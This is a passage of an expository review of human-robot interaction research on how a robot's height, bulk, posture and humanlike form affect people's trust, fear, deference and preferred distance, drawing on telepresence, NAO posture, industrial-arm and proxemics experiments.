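# How a robot's size and bodily form affect human trust, fear and deference

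## What is measured when people meet a robot

The field of human–robot interaction draws on engineering, psychology and design to study how people perceive, work with and respond to robots. A recurring question is whether people trust, fear or follow a robot differently because it is tall, heavy or shaped like a person. Someone who meets a robot in a hospital corridor sees its size and shape at once, but finds out how well it works later, if at all. People will act on a robot's mistakes if its body makes them follow it more than its accuracy merits, and they will avoid a useful robot if its body alarms them more than the danger justifies.

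Researchers do not agree on what counts as a robot. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It includes anything with a physical or simulated body, such as a figure in virtual reality, but excludes chatbots. Embodiment means having a physical body rather than only a voice or a screen. A virtual-reality figure is a borderline case because it has a shape and an apparent height but cannot collide with anyone.

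### The features of a body

"Size" and "appearance" cover several features that experiments often change together. Height is the simplest, though people may notice a robot's height relative to their own eye level, which drops by about 40 centimetres when they sit down. Bulk is the space a body fills and mass is its weight, so a bulky robot can be light. Humanlike form means a head, arms, torso, face or legs that resemble a person's, and it raises people's expectations of the robot. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, warn that a naive user who sees a human-shaped face will expect the robot to listen and talk. Humanlike form can also lead people to anthropomorphize, which means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. According to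 the uncanny valley hypothesis, people like a robot much less when it looks almost, but not quite, human.

Posture, the way a robot holds its body at a given moment, can change its outline considerably. Pepper, a wheeled robot with a humanlike upper body, is 48 centimetres wide with its arms down and 120 with them spread, according to *Pepper*, the documentation from its maker, Aldebaran. Physical presence is whether a robot is in the room or the same robot is shown on a video screen.

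The table sets the robots common in research beside humanoids that buyers or laboratories could get in 2026.

| Robot | Build | Height | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAO | small walking humanoid | 0.57 m | 5.5 kg |
| Pepper | humanlike upper body on wheels | 1.21 m | 27.8 kg |
| Giraff | screen on a wheeled stand | 1.35 to 1.73 m | 14 kg |
| Booster T1 | walking humanoid for research | 1.18 m | about 30 kg |
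| Unitree G1 | walking humanoid | 1.32 m | about 35 kg |
| 1X NEO | soft-bodied humanoid for the home | 1.68 m | 29.9 kg |

Maxtronics' current documentation, *Dimensions*, and an earlier Aldebaran specification, *NAO 6*, give the same height for NAO, and *NAO 6* also gives its mass. Giraff is a telepresence robot, a mobile screen through which a distant person speaks and moves about. Its heights are those of an early version, reported in Engadget's *Giraffe video conferencing robot to weird employees out*, and its mass is that of a later version, reported in a feasibility study, *Connecting the person with dementia and family*. The figures for the G1 come from Unitree, and those for the T1 from the robotics laboratory at Mexico's national university, UNAM. *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's launch announcement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), gives NEO's mass but not its height, which *For $20,000,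 a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports as 5 feet 6 inches.

None of these machines is clearly taller than an average man, and a "tall" robot in an experiment is often just the taller of two robots that are both below a standing adult's eye level. Height is a poor guide to mass. The G1 is 36 centimetres shorter than NEO but about five kilograms heavier.

If one group of people meets NAO and another meets Pepper, any difference in their behavior could have several causes. Pepper is twice as tall as NAO, but it also weighs five times as much, rolls instead of walking and carries a tablet on its chest. A robot like Giraff allows a cleaner comparison because the experimenter can raise the screen and leave the rest of the robot nearly unchanged.

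### Trust, fear and deference

Trust is the willingness to rely on a robot when misjudging it would have bad consequences. Letting a robot choose the background music therefore takes little trust. Overtrust is relying on a robot more than its reliability justifies. Fear ranges from mild unease, usually labeled anxiety or discomfort in questionnaires, to alarm. Perceived dominance is how strongly an observer rates a robot as commanding or in control, regardless of what it can do.

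Trust and fear are states of mind, while compliance and obedience are behaviours. Compliance is doing what a robot asks when one is free to refuse, such as handing it one's coat. Obedience is continuing to follow a robot in a position of authority after wanting to stop, as when a person who wants to leave carries on with a tedious task for an hour because the robot in charge keeps repeating that they must. Deference means complying with a robot, obeying it or adopting its judgement because the request, order or judgement comes from the robot, so taking its advice after checking it is not deference.

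People's trust in a robot, or fear of it, may not match how they behave towards it. Suppose a robot as tall as an adult stands in a hospital lobby and tells visitors that the lift is out of order and they should take the stairs. One visitor flinches, keeps well away from the robot and presses the lift button anyway, so she fears the robot but ignores it. A man behind her thinks the robot is probably mistaken but takes the stairs because arguing with a machine in front of strangers is embarrassing, so he complies without trusting it. A nurse who has watched the robot give out-of-date notices all week takes the stairs without a thought, which is overtrust. A researcher who counted only the people on the stairs would group the man with the nurse and miss the first visitor's fear.

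### Distance

Proxemics is the study of the distances people keep from others, and from robots. The American anthropologist Edward Hall began it in the 1960s by observing people, and researchers still usually use his four zones. The intimate zone runs from contact to about 0.45 metres and is for couples, or a parent with a child. The personal zone extends to 1.2 metres and is for friends chatting. The social zone extends to 3.6 metres and is for strangers and formal business, and the public zone beyond it is for speeches and lectures. Hall measured in feet and inches, which is one reason the metric figures vary slightly. In *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot*, Marmor, Leoste and colleagues (2024) put the boundaries at 50, 120 and 350 centimetres. They also stress that people do not calculate these distances. People notice the norm mainly when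 someone breaks it, and the size of the zones varies with culture, gender and occasion.

Comfort distance is how close a robot may come before a person wants it to stop. Experimenters measure it in two main ways. In one, the robot drives towards a standing or seated person, who says "stop" or presses a button when it is near enough. In the other, the person walks up to a stationary robot and stops where they feel comfortable. The person has full control when walking but only partial control when the robot is moving, so the two methods may give different distances for the same robot. Some researchers instead fix the distances in advance and ask for a rating after each approach.

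The approach method can also understate the distance at which people want a robot to stop, because the robot keeps moving while the person reacts and while it brakes. A robot that rolls at 0.6 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared covers 30 centimetres during a half-second reaction and another 9 while it slows. The final gap is then 39 centimetres smaller than the one at which the person first wanted it to stop, a difference of nearly the depth of Hall's intimate zone. If an experimenter records the final gap without correcting for the delay, people will appear to accept faster robots at closer range. The gap also depends on where the experimenter measures it from, since a wheeled base can stick out well in front of the robot's face.

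### Ratings and acts

Most of what researchers know about people's feelings towards robots comes from questionnaires, and three recur. One is the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and his co-authors assembled from earlier scales. People use it to rate a robot on five-point scales between pairs of opposite words. The 24 pairs, which HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists in full, cover anthropomorphism (machinelike or humanlike), animacy (dead or alive), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The safety pairs, such as anxious or relaxed, describe the rater's own state, so someone who gives a low safety score is uneasy but may still judge the robot harmless.

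Carpinella and colleagues built the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, or RoSAS, partly from Godspeed and published it in 2017. Respondents rate how closely each of 18 words fits robots. Six of the words measure competence (such as capable and reliable), six warmth (such as compassionate and happy) and six discomfort (such as scary, dangerous and aggressive), according to HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024). The database, run at George Mason University, scores scales against a checklist of good practice in test construction, and RoSAS scored 85 per cent and Godspeed 23 per cent. Godspeed lost marks partly because its original paper reports no test of validity, or whether the questions measure what they are meant to. Carpinella and colleagues validated RoSAS with people who looked at robots without interacting with them. Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge, in *Warmth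 and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, later applied it to encounters with a physically present, autonomous robot. Neither scale has an item for dominance or for trust as defined above, so researchers who want to measure those must add their own questions.

The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan, measures a person's general attitude to robots. Its 14 statements, which HRI Scale Database's *Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale* (2024) reproduces, include "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot" and a worry that robots will dominate society. Respondents say how far they agree, usually before they meet any robot, and researchers use the score to separate existing attitudes from reactions to the robot. Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and Reactions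 to Robot Behaviour*, gave an English version to 28 people in Britain who then shared a mock living room with a wheeled robot. People with more negative attitudes towards encounters with robots were less comfortable close to it, but the correlation of about 0.45 leaves roughly four fifths of the variation in comfort unexplained. The researchers also had to drop three items to make the scale internally consistent for British respondents, so a score from one country may not mean the same in another.

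Ratings are weaker evidence than behaviour. Bartneck and colleagues, who wrote one of these questionnaires, call the observation of behaviour "much more reliable", and note that people fill in a form after the experience and may give the answer that seems socially acceptable. Following a robot down an unfamiliar corridor also involves a risk that circling "reliable" on a form does not. Behaviour can be ambiguous too, since a step back can be fear or courtesy, and many feelings never show in behaviour. Heart rate and skin conductance register arousal as it happens but cannot distinguish anger from joy. Conclusions are safest when behaviour and ratings agree.

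### Who is controlling the robot

In many of these experiments, a hidden person controlled a robot that participants took to be autonomous, a method called Wizard of Oz. Riek reviewed 54 such experiments from 2001 to 2011 and found that 72 per cent used the hidden operator to handle speech, while fewer than 4 per cent reported measuring the operator's errors. The operator's work varies a great deal. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) compared three set-ups on one robot, a talking head with a projected face. In the most restricted, the operator watched a fixed camera view, read a transcript of the participant's speech and pressed buttons for prewritten lines. In the richest, the operator wore a headset and spoke freely, and the robot's face copied the operator's expressions. Participants preferred the robot in the headset set-up, although its body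 was the same in all three.

Hidden control helps researchers study the effect of a robot's body because an operator with a script can have a tall robot and a short one say the same things and make the same errors, which is hard to guarantee with autonomous robots. But the operator knows which robot is in the room and may unintentionally make the tall one act more firmly.

The Wizard of Oz method began as a temporary stand-in, and developers replaced the human operator with software piece by piece. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) criticises a field that has largely stopped using it that way. Language models are now changing the operator's role. In the experiment that *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports, software agents ran the robot and another agent summarised faults for the experimenter, who decided whether to take over.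 Remote operators have also reached the consumer market. Jang and colleagues offer NEO's buyers a company "Expert" who guides the robot through chores it does not know. Buyers are told about the expert, whereas participants in a Wizard of Oz study do not learn about the operator until the study ends.

### When a reaction is unwarranted

Deference is unwarranted when it does not match a robot's reliability, and fear is unwarranted when it does not match the robot's physical hazard. Researchers can test for either by changing the robot's body, keeping its reliability or hazard the same, and seeing whether people's reactions change. Suppose a tall robot and a short one run the same software and each give correct directions 80 per cent of the time, but people follow the tall one 90 per cent of the time and the short one 60 per cent. Accuracy cannot explain the difference of 30 percentage points.

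That result would not show which group made the mistake. Someone with no better information does best by always following advice that is right four times in five, so in this example the people who ignored the short robot lost more. To show that a tall body produces overtrust, an experimenter needs to give people advice they have good reason to doubt and measure how many follow it anyway. Even then, the result would not show that those people were foolish, because a stranger with only the body to go on may sensibly but wrongly guess that a larger machine is a more serious one.

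Fear is harder to test because a robot's body can be a real hazard. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* (Karwowski, Szynkiewicz and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz, 2024), a review of how robots should move among people, treats physical safety and perceived safety as separate requirements, and a robot can meet either without the other. A taller robot that is also heavier can do more damage when it falls, so extra fear of it may be justified. Raising a light screen on a stand adds much less danger, so a large increase in fear would be questionable. Short robots can also be dangerous. Unitree tells users of the G1, which is about as tall as a nine-year-old, to keep a sufficient distance because of its power.

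Researchers hold four broad views of how a robot's body affects trust, fear and deference. Some think tall, imposing robots gain authority much as tall people do. Others think a larger body mainly makes people afraid and keeps them at a distance. A third group thinks people comply more with small, friendly robots because they find them likeable and unthreatening. A fourth thinks the robot's role and behaviour matter more than its body, and that most effects of size shrink once people know what the robot is there to do.

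## The view that tall and imposing robots gain authority as tall people do

Many people treat height as a sign of status, and some researchers expect them to do the same with machines. These researchers draw on evidence that people defer to tall people and on a theory that people respond to machines much as they respond to one another. If both hold, people should find a tall robot more commanding than a short one that runs the same software, and should follow its instructions more often.

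### Height among people

Timothy Judge and Daniel Cable analysed four large studies and reported in 2004 that taller people earn considerably more over a lifetime, according to the University of Florida's *Tall People Earn More Money and Respect*. Judge found this troubling because only a few jobs, such as professional basketball, require height. Later research in the British Medical Journal, covering more than 120,000 people, linked height to financial success more strongly in men than in women, according to the magazine Money.

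Tall people's higher pay does not prove that others defer to height, because tall people may also have grown up healthier or in richer homes, and either could explain their success. Stulp, Buunk and colleagues (2015) review such explanations in *Human Height Is Positively Related to Interpersonal Dominance in Dyadic Interactions* and doubt that they fully explain the advantage of height, partly because taller people rise further than their shorter siblings. *The height leadership advantage in men and women* describes a more direct test, an experiment that changed only how tall a person seemed. People rated the taller version as more of a leader. The effect was larger for men, and it came from the impression that tall men are more dominant, healthier and more intelligent. Tall women seemed more intelligent, but not more dominant or healthier.

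To test whether these impressions change what people do, Stulp and colleagues watched strangers outside a supermarket in a Dutch city, where scaffolding and later parked bicycles left room on the pavement for only one person at a time. When two people of the same sex reached the gap together from opposite sides, the taller one went first in 67 per cent of 46 encounters. The rate was 75 per cent among pairs who looked less than 15 years apart in age.

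The researchers then sent assistants of different heights down a busy shopping street against the flow of more than a thousand pedestrians. The assistants walked straight ahead and avoided eye contact. The researchers estimated that 54 per cent of pedestrians would step aside for a man of 170 centimetres and 84 per cent for a man of 200. For women, the estimates rose from 55 per cent at 160 centimetres to 79 per cent at 183. The differences between the extremes are large, but height accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in whether people gave way to a man and about 5 per cent for a woman. The observers also knew what the study was meant to show.

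In another test, an assistant leaned against a wall, looking at a phone and partly blocking a passage. The assistant's height made no detectable difference to whether passers-by kept to their path. Passers-by approached from behind, and Stulp and colleagues suspect that they did not experience this as a meeting with another person. Height may therefore matter mainly when two people face each other.

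Height could produce these results in two ways. Other people may see a tall person as stronger or more authoritative, and yield. Tall people may also think more highly of themselves, perhaps because they won more contests as children, and act with more confidence. An autonomous robot has no self-esteem to raise, so its height can help it only by changing how people see it. Some evidence suggests that this is enough. In a video negotiation that Stulp and colleagues describe, people had more influence when the camera filmed them from below, which made them look tall, than when it filmed them from above. Confidence matters too, since people given a tall avatar in virtual reality made more selfish offers in economic games. *High and Mighty* (Stulp, Buunk and colleagues, 2012) linked height to authority among professional football referees, but a tall referee could benefit from both confidence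 and other people's perceptions.

### From people to machines

The "computers are social actors" theory extends these findings to robots. It holds that people apply to technology the scripts they have learned for dealing with other people, especially when the technology does something social, such as talking back in a human voice. Stein, Cimander and Appel (2022), in *Power-Posing Robots*, summarise evidence that people ascribe personalities to robots, smart speakers and phones, and grow attached to them. People do this even with text chatbots, which have no body, but a humanlike body makes it easier to attribute human traits to a machine.

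Someone who steps aside for a tall stranger does not first work out whether the stranger deserves it. The theory predicts that if this response is automatic, a tall robot will also trigger it, even in a person who knows that a manufacturer chose the robot's height.

Stein and colleagues also note that a bond between a person and a machine runs one way only, so people may expect different things of it than of a bond with another person, and that several researchers warn against assuming that every finding of social psychology applies to robots. The theory also does not specify which human cues will work. Only experiments can show whether a tall robot prompts the script for a tall person or the one for a large piece of equipment.

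### The telepresence experiment

The experiment that bears most directly on authority used telepresence robots. Rae, Takayama and Mutlu published it as a conference paper, *The influence of height in robot-mediated communication* (2013), and Rae's doctoral dissertation, *How Telepresence Robots Shape Communication* (2015), gives a full account.

Forty adults aged 18 to 70 took part, ten in each of four groups. Each sat in a chair and adjusted it until their eyes were 119 centimetres from the floor, supposedly to calibrate a camera. A robot then drove in, its screen showing the live face of a 20-year-old woman about 2,000 miles away. The experimenter introduced her as another participant, but she worked for the researchers and followed a script. The top of the screen was 104 centimetres from the floor on the short robot and 144 on the tall one, so most standing adults would have looked down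 at either. For the seated participants, her face was roughly 15 centimetres below eye level on the short robot and 15 above it on the tall one.

The experimenter then named either the participant or the woman on the screen as team leader. The leader had to make sure the pair agreed on an answer in time, but could not impose one.

The pair's main task was a survival puzzle. Participants read about a bus crash in the New Mexico desert and ranked nine items, such as a map and a cosmetic mirror, by their importance for staying alive. A computer program then gave the woman a ranking that differed from each participant's by the same amount. The pair had up to 12 minutes to discuss the items and agree on a ranking. The researchers measured how far this ranking was from the woman's original one, and a smaller distance meant that she had more influence on the decision.

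When the woman was leader, the final ranking differed from hers by 4.80 points with the tall robot and 9.60 points with the short one. When the participant was leader, the robot's height made no significant difference. Height and role had an effect only in combination.

The evidence for that combination is weak, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The comparison between 4.80 and 9.60 gave a p-value of 0.014, but the statistical model used also adjusts for each participant's own height. Without that adjustment, two groups of ten people with those averages and spreads give a t-statistic of about 1.8, below the 2.1 or so that the usual test requires. The scores of people who faced the short robot also varied more than twice as much as the others, so a few very stubborn participants could account for much of the gap.

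The pair then played four rounds of the ultimatum game for an imaginary 100 dollars. One player proposes how to split the money, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. The participant proposed the split in two rounds, and in the last round the woman offered 75 to 25 in her own favour. Neither the robot's height nor the assigned role changed what participants proposed or whether they accepted the unfair offer. Rae suggests that the survival task had already put the pair in a cooperative mood. If so, any authority the tall robot gave its user did not last into the next task.

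Height did affect how participants behaved and felt in the conversation. They spoke for 66 per cent of the time with the short robot and 59 per cent with the tall one, and they thought better of themselves after talking with the short one. Their sense of control over the conversation depended on who was leader, not on the robot's height. Rae also gave them a 32-item questionnaire on how dominant the other person seemed, but their answers did not group as its designers intended, so Rae could not tell from them whether the woman seemed more dominant on a tall robot.

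Rae interprets these results to mean that the short robot undermined leaders, because their role and body did not match, and that the tall robot had no effect in either role, rather than that people comply more with tall robots. Participants who had to follow a leader they were looking down at may have found the mismatch uncomfortable and pushed back. They leaned towards the robot in an open, aggressive posture more than any other group did. Rae also suggests that a robot the height of a child prompted adults to lecture it as they would a child.

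Rae's reading is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because it tested only two heights, one above the participant's eye level and one below. The tall robot may have gained authority, or the short one may have lost it. A third robot at eye level could have distinguished between these explanations.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether machines themselves gain authority from height, because participants were arguing with a woman whose face they could see on the robot. Their response to its height can be explained without the theory that people treat computers as social actors, since people who respond to height in a video call might do the same when the video is shown on a robot. Rae's advice to designers also concerns human users, recommending a taller robot for executives who negotiate or doctors who prescribe treatment, and a shorter one for colleagues who want to get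 on with their team.

An experiment in augmented reality, where a headset adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room, produced a similar result. In *Influence of Size in Augmented Reality Telepresence Avatars*, Walker, Szafir and Rae (2019) showed 40 people a remote person as a realistic three-dimensional figure, either life-size or scaled down. The researchers again named one of the pair as leader. The life-size figure had significantly more influence, and participants paid less attention to the small one. No figure was larger than life-size, so this looks more like a penalty for being small than a reward for being big. The small figure may also have had less influence because participants paid it less attention, rather than because it seemed less dominant.

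### Size and posture in a humanoid

Stein and colleagues tested the effect of the robot's own body, without a human operator. They edited photographs of NAO, a small walking humanoid, to show it either at its real height of about 55 centimetres or at about 160, the height of a fairly short adult. In one picture NAO sat alone beside an electric socket, included for scale, and in the other it stood in a group of people. Half of the participants saw it in an expansive pose, with legs apart, hands on hips or behind its head, chin up and eyes on the viewer. The rest saw a closed pose, with arms together in front, head down and gaze averted. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and 204 people completed the online experiment.

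Posture had a large effect on how dominant and competent the robot seemed. On a seven-point scale, people rated the expansive NAO 3.09 for dominance and the closed one 2.01. For competence, the scores were 4.17 and 3.31. Posture did not change how threatening or eerie the robot seemed. Size had no significant effect on any rating, and it did not strengthen the effect of posture, although the researchers had expected it to. In the expansive pose, the adult-sized robot scored 3.12 for dominance and the child-sized one 3.05.

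Tripling NAO's apparent height affected its authority less than putting its hands on its hips did, which counts against the view that a robot's height works like a person's. Stein and colleagues had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. They also warn that a real adult-sized machine would probably seem more dominant than a picture of one. NAO may also have been a poor choice, since people often describe it as cute, and even in its expansive pose it scored below the middle of the dominance scale.

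*Robot Dominance Expression Through Parameter-based Behaviour Modulation* (Peters, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) independently supports the finding about posture. The researchers wrote software that makes any of NAO's movements more or less expansive by shifting the angles of the head, shoulders, hips and legs in proportion to a setting from −1 (fully submissive) to 1 (fully dominant). At the dominant end, NAO tilts its head up, holds its arms away from its body, spreads its legs and straightens its knees.

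Peters and colleagues showed 772 people online photographs of 11 robot postures each. Viewers rated the expansive postures at 3.26 for dominance on a five-point scale and the enclosed ones at 2.69. The difference was slightly greater when the robot NAO stood on a table than when it stood on the floor, so a raised position seems to add to the effect of an assertive posture. Another 31 people watched a real NAO perform ten gestures and rated the expansive ones at 5.6 and the enclosed ones at 4.58 on a nine-point scale. Expansive gestures did not make the robot any more or less pleasant to watch. Because the photographs and the physical robot produced similar results, the effect of posture is less likely to depend on the use of pictures.

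### Movement and industrial arms

A robot can appear high in status without having a humanlike form. Li, Cuadra and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating dominance in a nonanthropomorphic robot using locomotion*, drew on improvised theatre, where actors learn to play high or low status through movement. They programmed a mobile robot of this kind to move in two styles as it approached people, left them or moved from side to side. The 25 participants described the robot as higher in status when it moved quickly and animatedly in the foreground than when it moved slowly at the edge of the scene. They also used fewer negative words about the high-status style, except when the robot was leaving, perhaps because a brisk exit seemed rude.

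Because Li and colleagues changed speed, position and liveliness together, their result does not show which of these mattered. The effect of speed alone is uncertain. Peters and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which faster movement made a robot seem more dominant and another in which it made a robot seem less dominant. They suspect the effect depends on the robot's body, the movements and the situation.

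Gestures that depend on human anatomy transfer less well to robots. In *Collaborating eye to eye*, Arntz, Straßmann and colleagues (2022) filmed YuMi, an industrial robot with two arms and no head or hips, imitating three human displays of dominance: hands on hips, crossed arms, and arms spread wide. A total of 115 people rated videos of the gestures, each filmed from the eye height of a seated worker, an average woman and an average man. The researchers were looking for gestures to avoid, because they regard dominance as a fault in a robot meant to share a workbench.

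Crossed arms made YuMi seem slightly more dominant than hands on hips, with average ratings of 2.93 and 3.18 on a five-point scale where lower numbers mean more dominant. The researchers had chosen a wide spread of the arms as a threatening gesture, but people found it the most likeable, friendly and harmless. Perhaps they saw the robot as opening its arms in welcome. A human gesture can evidently take on the opposite meaning when a robot lacks the body parts that make the gesture clear.

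Viewing height had a small effect in the direction that research on human height would predict. On a five-point scale, YuMi scored 2.98 from the seated position and 3.18 from the standing man's, so people found it a little more dominant when they saw it from lower down. They also found it slightly less friendly, but no more threatening. The effect on dominance was much weaker than the effect of height among people in a Dutch shopping street.

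Research on the size of industrial robot arms is more relevant to trust than to authority, because an arm on an assembly line gives no orders. In *Does size matter?*, Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues (2024) compared two collaborative robots, arms designed to work beside people without a cage. The two looked alike, but one weighed 11.2 kilograms and could reach half a metre, while the other weighed 33.5 kilograms and could reach 1.3 metres. Both hung above a workbench. Thirty-two people who had never worked with such a robot assembled either a simple mechanical part or a more complex tile cutter with its help. Each person worked with both robots at two speeds and did every combination twice.

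Participants rated the large arm as slightly safer, more efficient, more fluent and more trustworthy. Some had expected it to make them anxious, but while working they watched the gripper, which was the same on both arms. Many said afterwards that the large arm seemed steadier and more reliable. Gervasi and colleagues also measured "dominance", by which they meant how much in control the participants themselves felt. Participants felt less in control with the large arm at first, but this feeling recovered when they repeated the task.

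Other researchers have not found the gain in trust. Montini and Rocco (2024), in *Impact of Collaborative Robots on Human Trust, Anxiety, and Workload*, found that the size of the arm did not significantly affect trust, anxiety or workload. Haney, Ammons and Choi, in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, had 56 people work opposite simulated arms of three sizes in a virtual-reality room. Trust stayed at around 90 out of 100 for all three sizes, and fell slightly when the arm moved fast. Fear was slightly higher with the largest arm than with the smallest, 1.44 against 1.35 on a six-point scale, though participants knew that a virtual arm could not hit them.

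Haney and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Gervasi's because a real small arm may look less stable than a real large one, while simulated arms all look equally stable. If that is right, Gervasi's participants were judging how well the machine moved, and what they saw gave them a reason to trust the larger arm more. A tall person's advantage in a narrow passage has no such basis in performance.

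### Which human cues carry over

Of the cues that give people authority, posture carries over best to robots. It changed ratings of dominance in two separate research groups' experiments with NAO, both in photographs and with the real robot. Movement can have a similar effect without a humanlike body, although the evidence comes from only 25 people. A low viewpoint has a weak effect, and the meaning of particular gestures is unpredictable on an industrial robot. The evidence on size is mixed. It made no significant difference to how people rated NAO. In the telepresence experiment, participants spoke for less of the time with the tall robot and came away with a lower opinion of themselves, whoever was leader. However, height affected the woman's influence on the final ranking only when she had also been put in charge.

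The effect of posture may carry over from people to robots better than the effect of height. A wide stance and a raised chin show how an individual is behaving at that moment, and people can read the same behaviour into a machine. Tall men gain part of their advantage from seeming healthier, but a robot has no health to infer. Height also separates adults from children, which may be why the clearest penalties fell on a child-height robot and a shrunken avatar. If so, a robot would lose authority by being small enough to look like a child or a toy, but would gain little from being taller than an adult. None of these experiments used a robot that towered over standing people, so whether extra height adds authority is unknown.

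The larger weakness of the view is that these studies don't show whether people defer to robots that seem dominant. Stein, Peters, Li and Arntz all asked people how dominant or high in status a robot seemed, but none asked them to obey it, take its advice or get out of its way. Rae measured influence but had no sound measure of perceived dominance. Supporting the view would take a single experiment showing that a robot's body makes it seem dominant and that people defer to it for that reason. Seeming dominant might equally make people resist, and in an experiment with a robotic service table, people complied more with the smaller version.

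## The view that a larger body mainly causes fear and distance

On this view, people see a large moving robot as something that might hurt them. Its size makes them anxious, and they want it to stop further away, but they do not think it is more intelligent or has more right to give orders.

Measuring distance alone cannot test this view. *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann et al., 2025) lists social status among the factors that affect how much space people leave around one another, so someone might keep back from a tall robot out of respect as well as fear. Evidence for the view would have to show that people who keep their distance also feel anxious, and that they do not rate the robot as more intelligent or follow it more readily.

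### Why threat would increase distance

Psychologists describe personal space partly as a protective margin, and feeling threatened seems to distort how people judge it. In experiments that Oechsner and colleagues review, people judged dangerous objects to be nearer and faster than harmless ones, and expected threatening objects to reach them sooner than neutral ones. If a big robot looks dangerous, the same error would make people stop its approach sooner.

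Oechsner and colleagues tested the link between danger and distance with a robot whose body never changed. In a laboratory set up as a kitchen, an arm on an overhead rail brought 48 people nine household items, from a sponge to a chef's knife. Participants adjusted the arm's speed and stopping distance and repeated each delivery until both settings felt comfortable. Each item already had a score from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it seemed in a robot's grip, and preferred speed and distance both changed linearly with that score. People evidently choose their distance from a machine according to the harm they imagine it could do. A larger body should have the same effect if people take size as a sign of danger.

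Height does affect how much space people leave around each other. In *Factors Influencing The Human Preferred Interaction Distance*, Rajamohan, Scully-Allison and colleagues cite research in which people wanted more room around a taller person, including an experiment with assistants 1.6 and 1.9 metres tall.

### Stopping robots of three sizes

In *Effect of the Size Factor on Psychological Threat of a Mobile Robot*, Hiroi and Ito (2009) measured both anxiety and distance, using mobile robots 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 metres tall. One of the robots started 3 metres from a man and moved towards him at up to 0.4 metres a second, so it would have taken at least seven and a half seconds to reach him. He pressed a switch to stop the robot when he felt anxious, and the researchers measured the gap between them. He then filled in a questionnaire comparing his anxiety about the three sizes.

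The 19 men tended to stop the larger robots further away, and they felt most anxious about the 1.8-metre one. Some felt anxious even about the 0.6-metre robot.

The experiment suits the question unusually well because the tallest robot was about as tall as an adult man, and participants were told to stop the robot when they felt anxious, which links the distance to fear. But Hiroi and Ito describe the effect on distance only as a tendency, and all 19 participants were men, so the experiment can't show how women would react.

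The same group later tried to make a bulky household robot less frightening. In a Japanese conference paper, Hiroi, Mori and colleagues (2015) used augmented reality to draw a small robot on top of a box-shaped machine that drove towards people. Participants preferred the smallest of three sizes of the drawn figure.

### Robots that differ in height and in other ways

An older experiment by Butler and Agah found a similar aversion to tall robots, but it changed the robot's height and shape together, a flaw that recurs in this research. According to *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021), Butler and Agah made a mobile robot taller by mounting a humanoid body on its base, with heights ranging from 35 to 170 centimetres. People felt more uncomfortable when the tall version approached, but either its height or its human shape could have caused the discomfort.

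Walters varied height and shape separately, using robots of 120 and 140 centimetres that looked either mechanical or slightly human. Participants had no overall preference for the short or the tall robot, and height made no significant difference to how close they let a robot come. A difference of 20 centimetres may be too small to matter.

Rajamohan and colleagues at the University of Nevada, Reno, tested a wider range of heights. They set the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms and a telescoping spine, to 133 or 164.5 centimetres, and used the 58-centimetre NAO as the short robot. The participants were forty students, half of them women, who had never interacted with a robot. The researchers explained Hall's four zones, then named each one and had the students mark its edge at all three robot heights. Students did this both by walking up to the robot and by calling "stop" as it approached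 at 0.1 metres a second.

Every zone grew with the robot's height. When the robot approached, men put the edge of their personal zone at 43 centimetres from NAO, 52 from the lower PR2 and 60 from the raised one. Women put it at 51, 60 and 74. NAO differs from the PR2 in many ways besides height, so the better test of height is between the two PR2 settings, which differ in little except a 31.5-centimetre extension of the spine. That extra height added 8 centimetres to the men's distance and 14 to the women's.

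The women averaged 158 centimetres and the men 179, so the raised PR2 was taller than the average woman but shorter than the average man. Rajamohan and colleagues suggest this may explain why the difference between the sexes widened with the tallest robot. They regard height as a cue to dominance, which leaves open whether fear or status explains the effect. Because the women were also shorter, the experiment cannot separate the effect of sex from that of relative height.

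Students had just learned about the zones and judged three robots of obviously different sizes one after another, so many could have guessed that size was supposed to matter. They were also marking where a zone ended rather than stopping a robot when it became frightening. The questionnaire results do suggest discomfort, since students rated NAO most favourably and the raised PR2 least favourably.

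Students let the robot come slightly closer to them than they went to it, and Rajamohan and colleagues infer that people are more comfortable when a robot does the approaching. The difference was at most 3.4 centimetres, which the robot covers in a third of a second at its speed of 0.1 metres a second. The researcher would need about that long to hear "stop" and halt the robot, so this delay could account for the whole difference.

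### When a robot comes too close

In most of these experiments, people say where a robot should stop. Joosse and colleagues instead sent a robot too close without warning and compared the reactions with those to a person who did the same. They told 85 people that the study was about how people process visual information, and asked each to find five characters on a *Where's Waldo* poster. They had digitally removed two so that nobody could finish early. A minute after the experimenter left, either an assistant of the participant's own sex or a robot about 140 centimetres tall came up from the right and tried to enter the participant's intimate zone. It moved at either 0.4 or 1.0 metres a second.

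Two people then watched the videos and scored participants' signs of anxiety or surprise, pleasant expressions, and steps away. On a combined scale from 3 to 15, participants scored 11.26 with the human assistant and 9.71 with the robot. They showed fewer negative and positive emotions towards the robot, but moved away from it about as much as from the person. The speed of approach made no significant difference.

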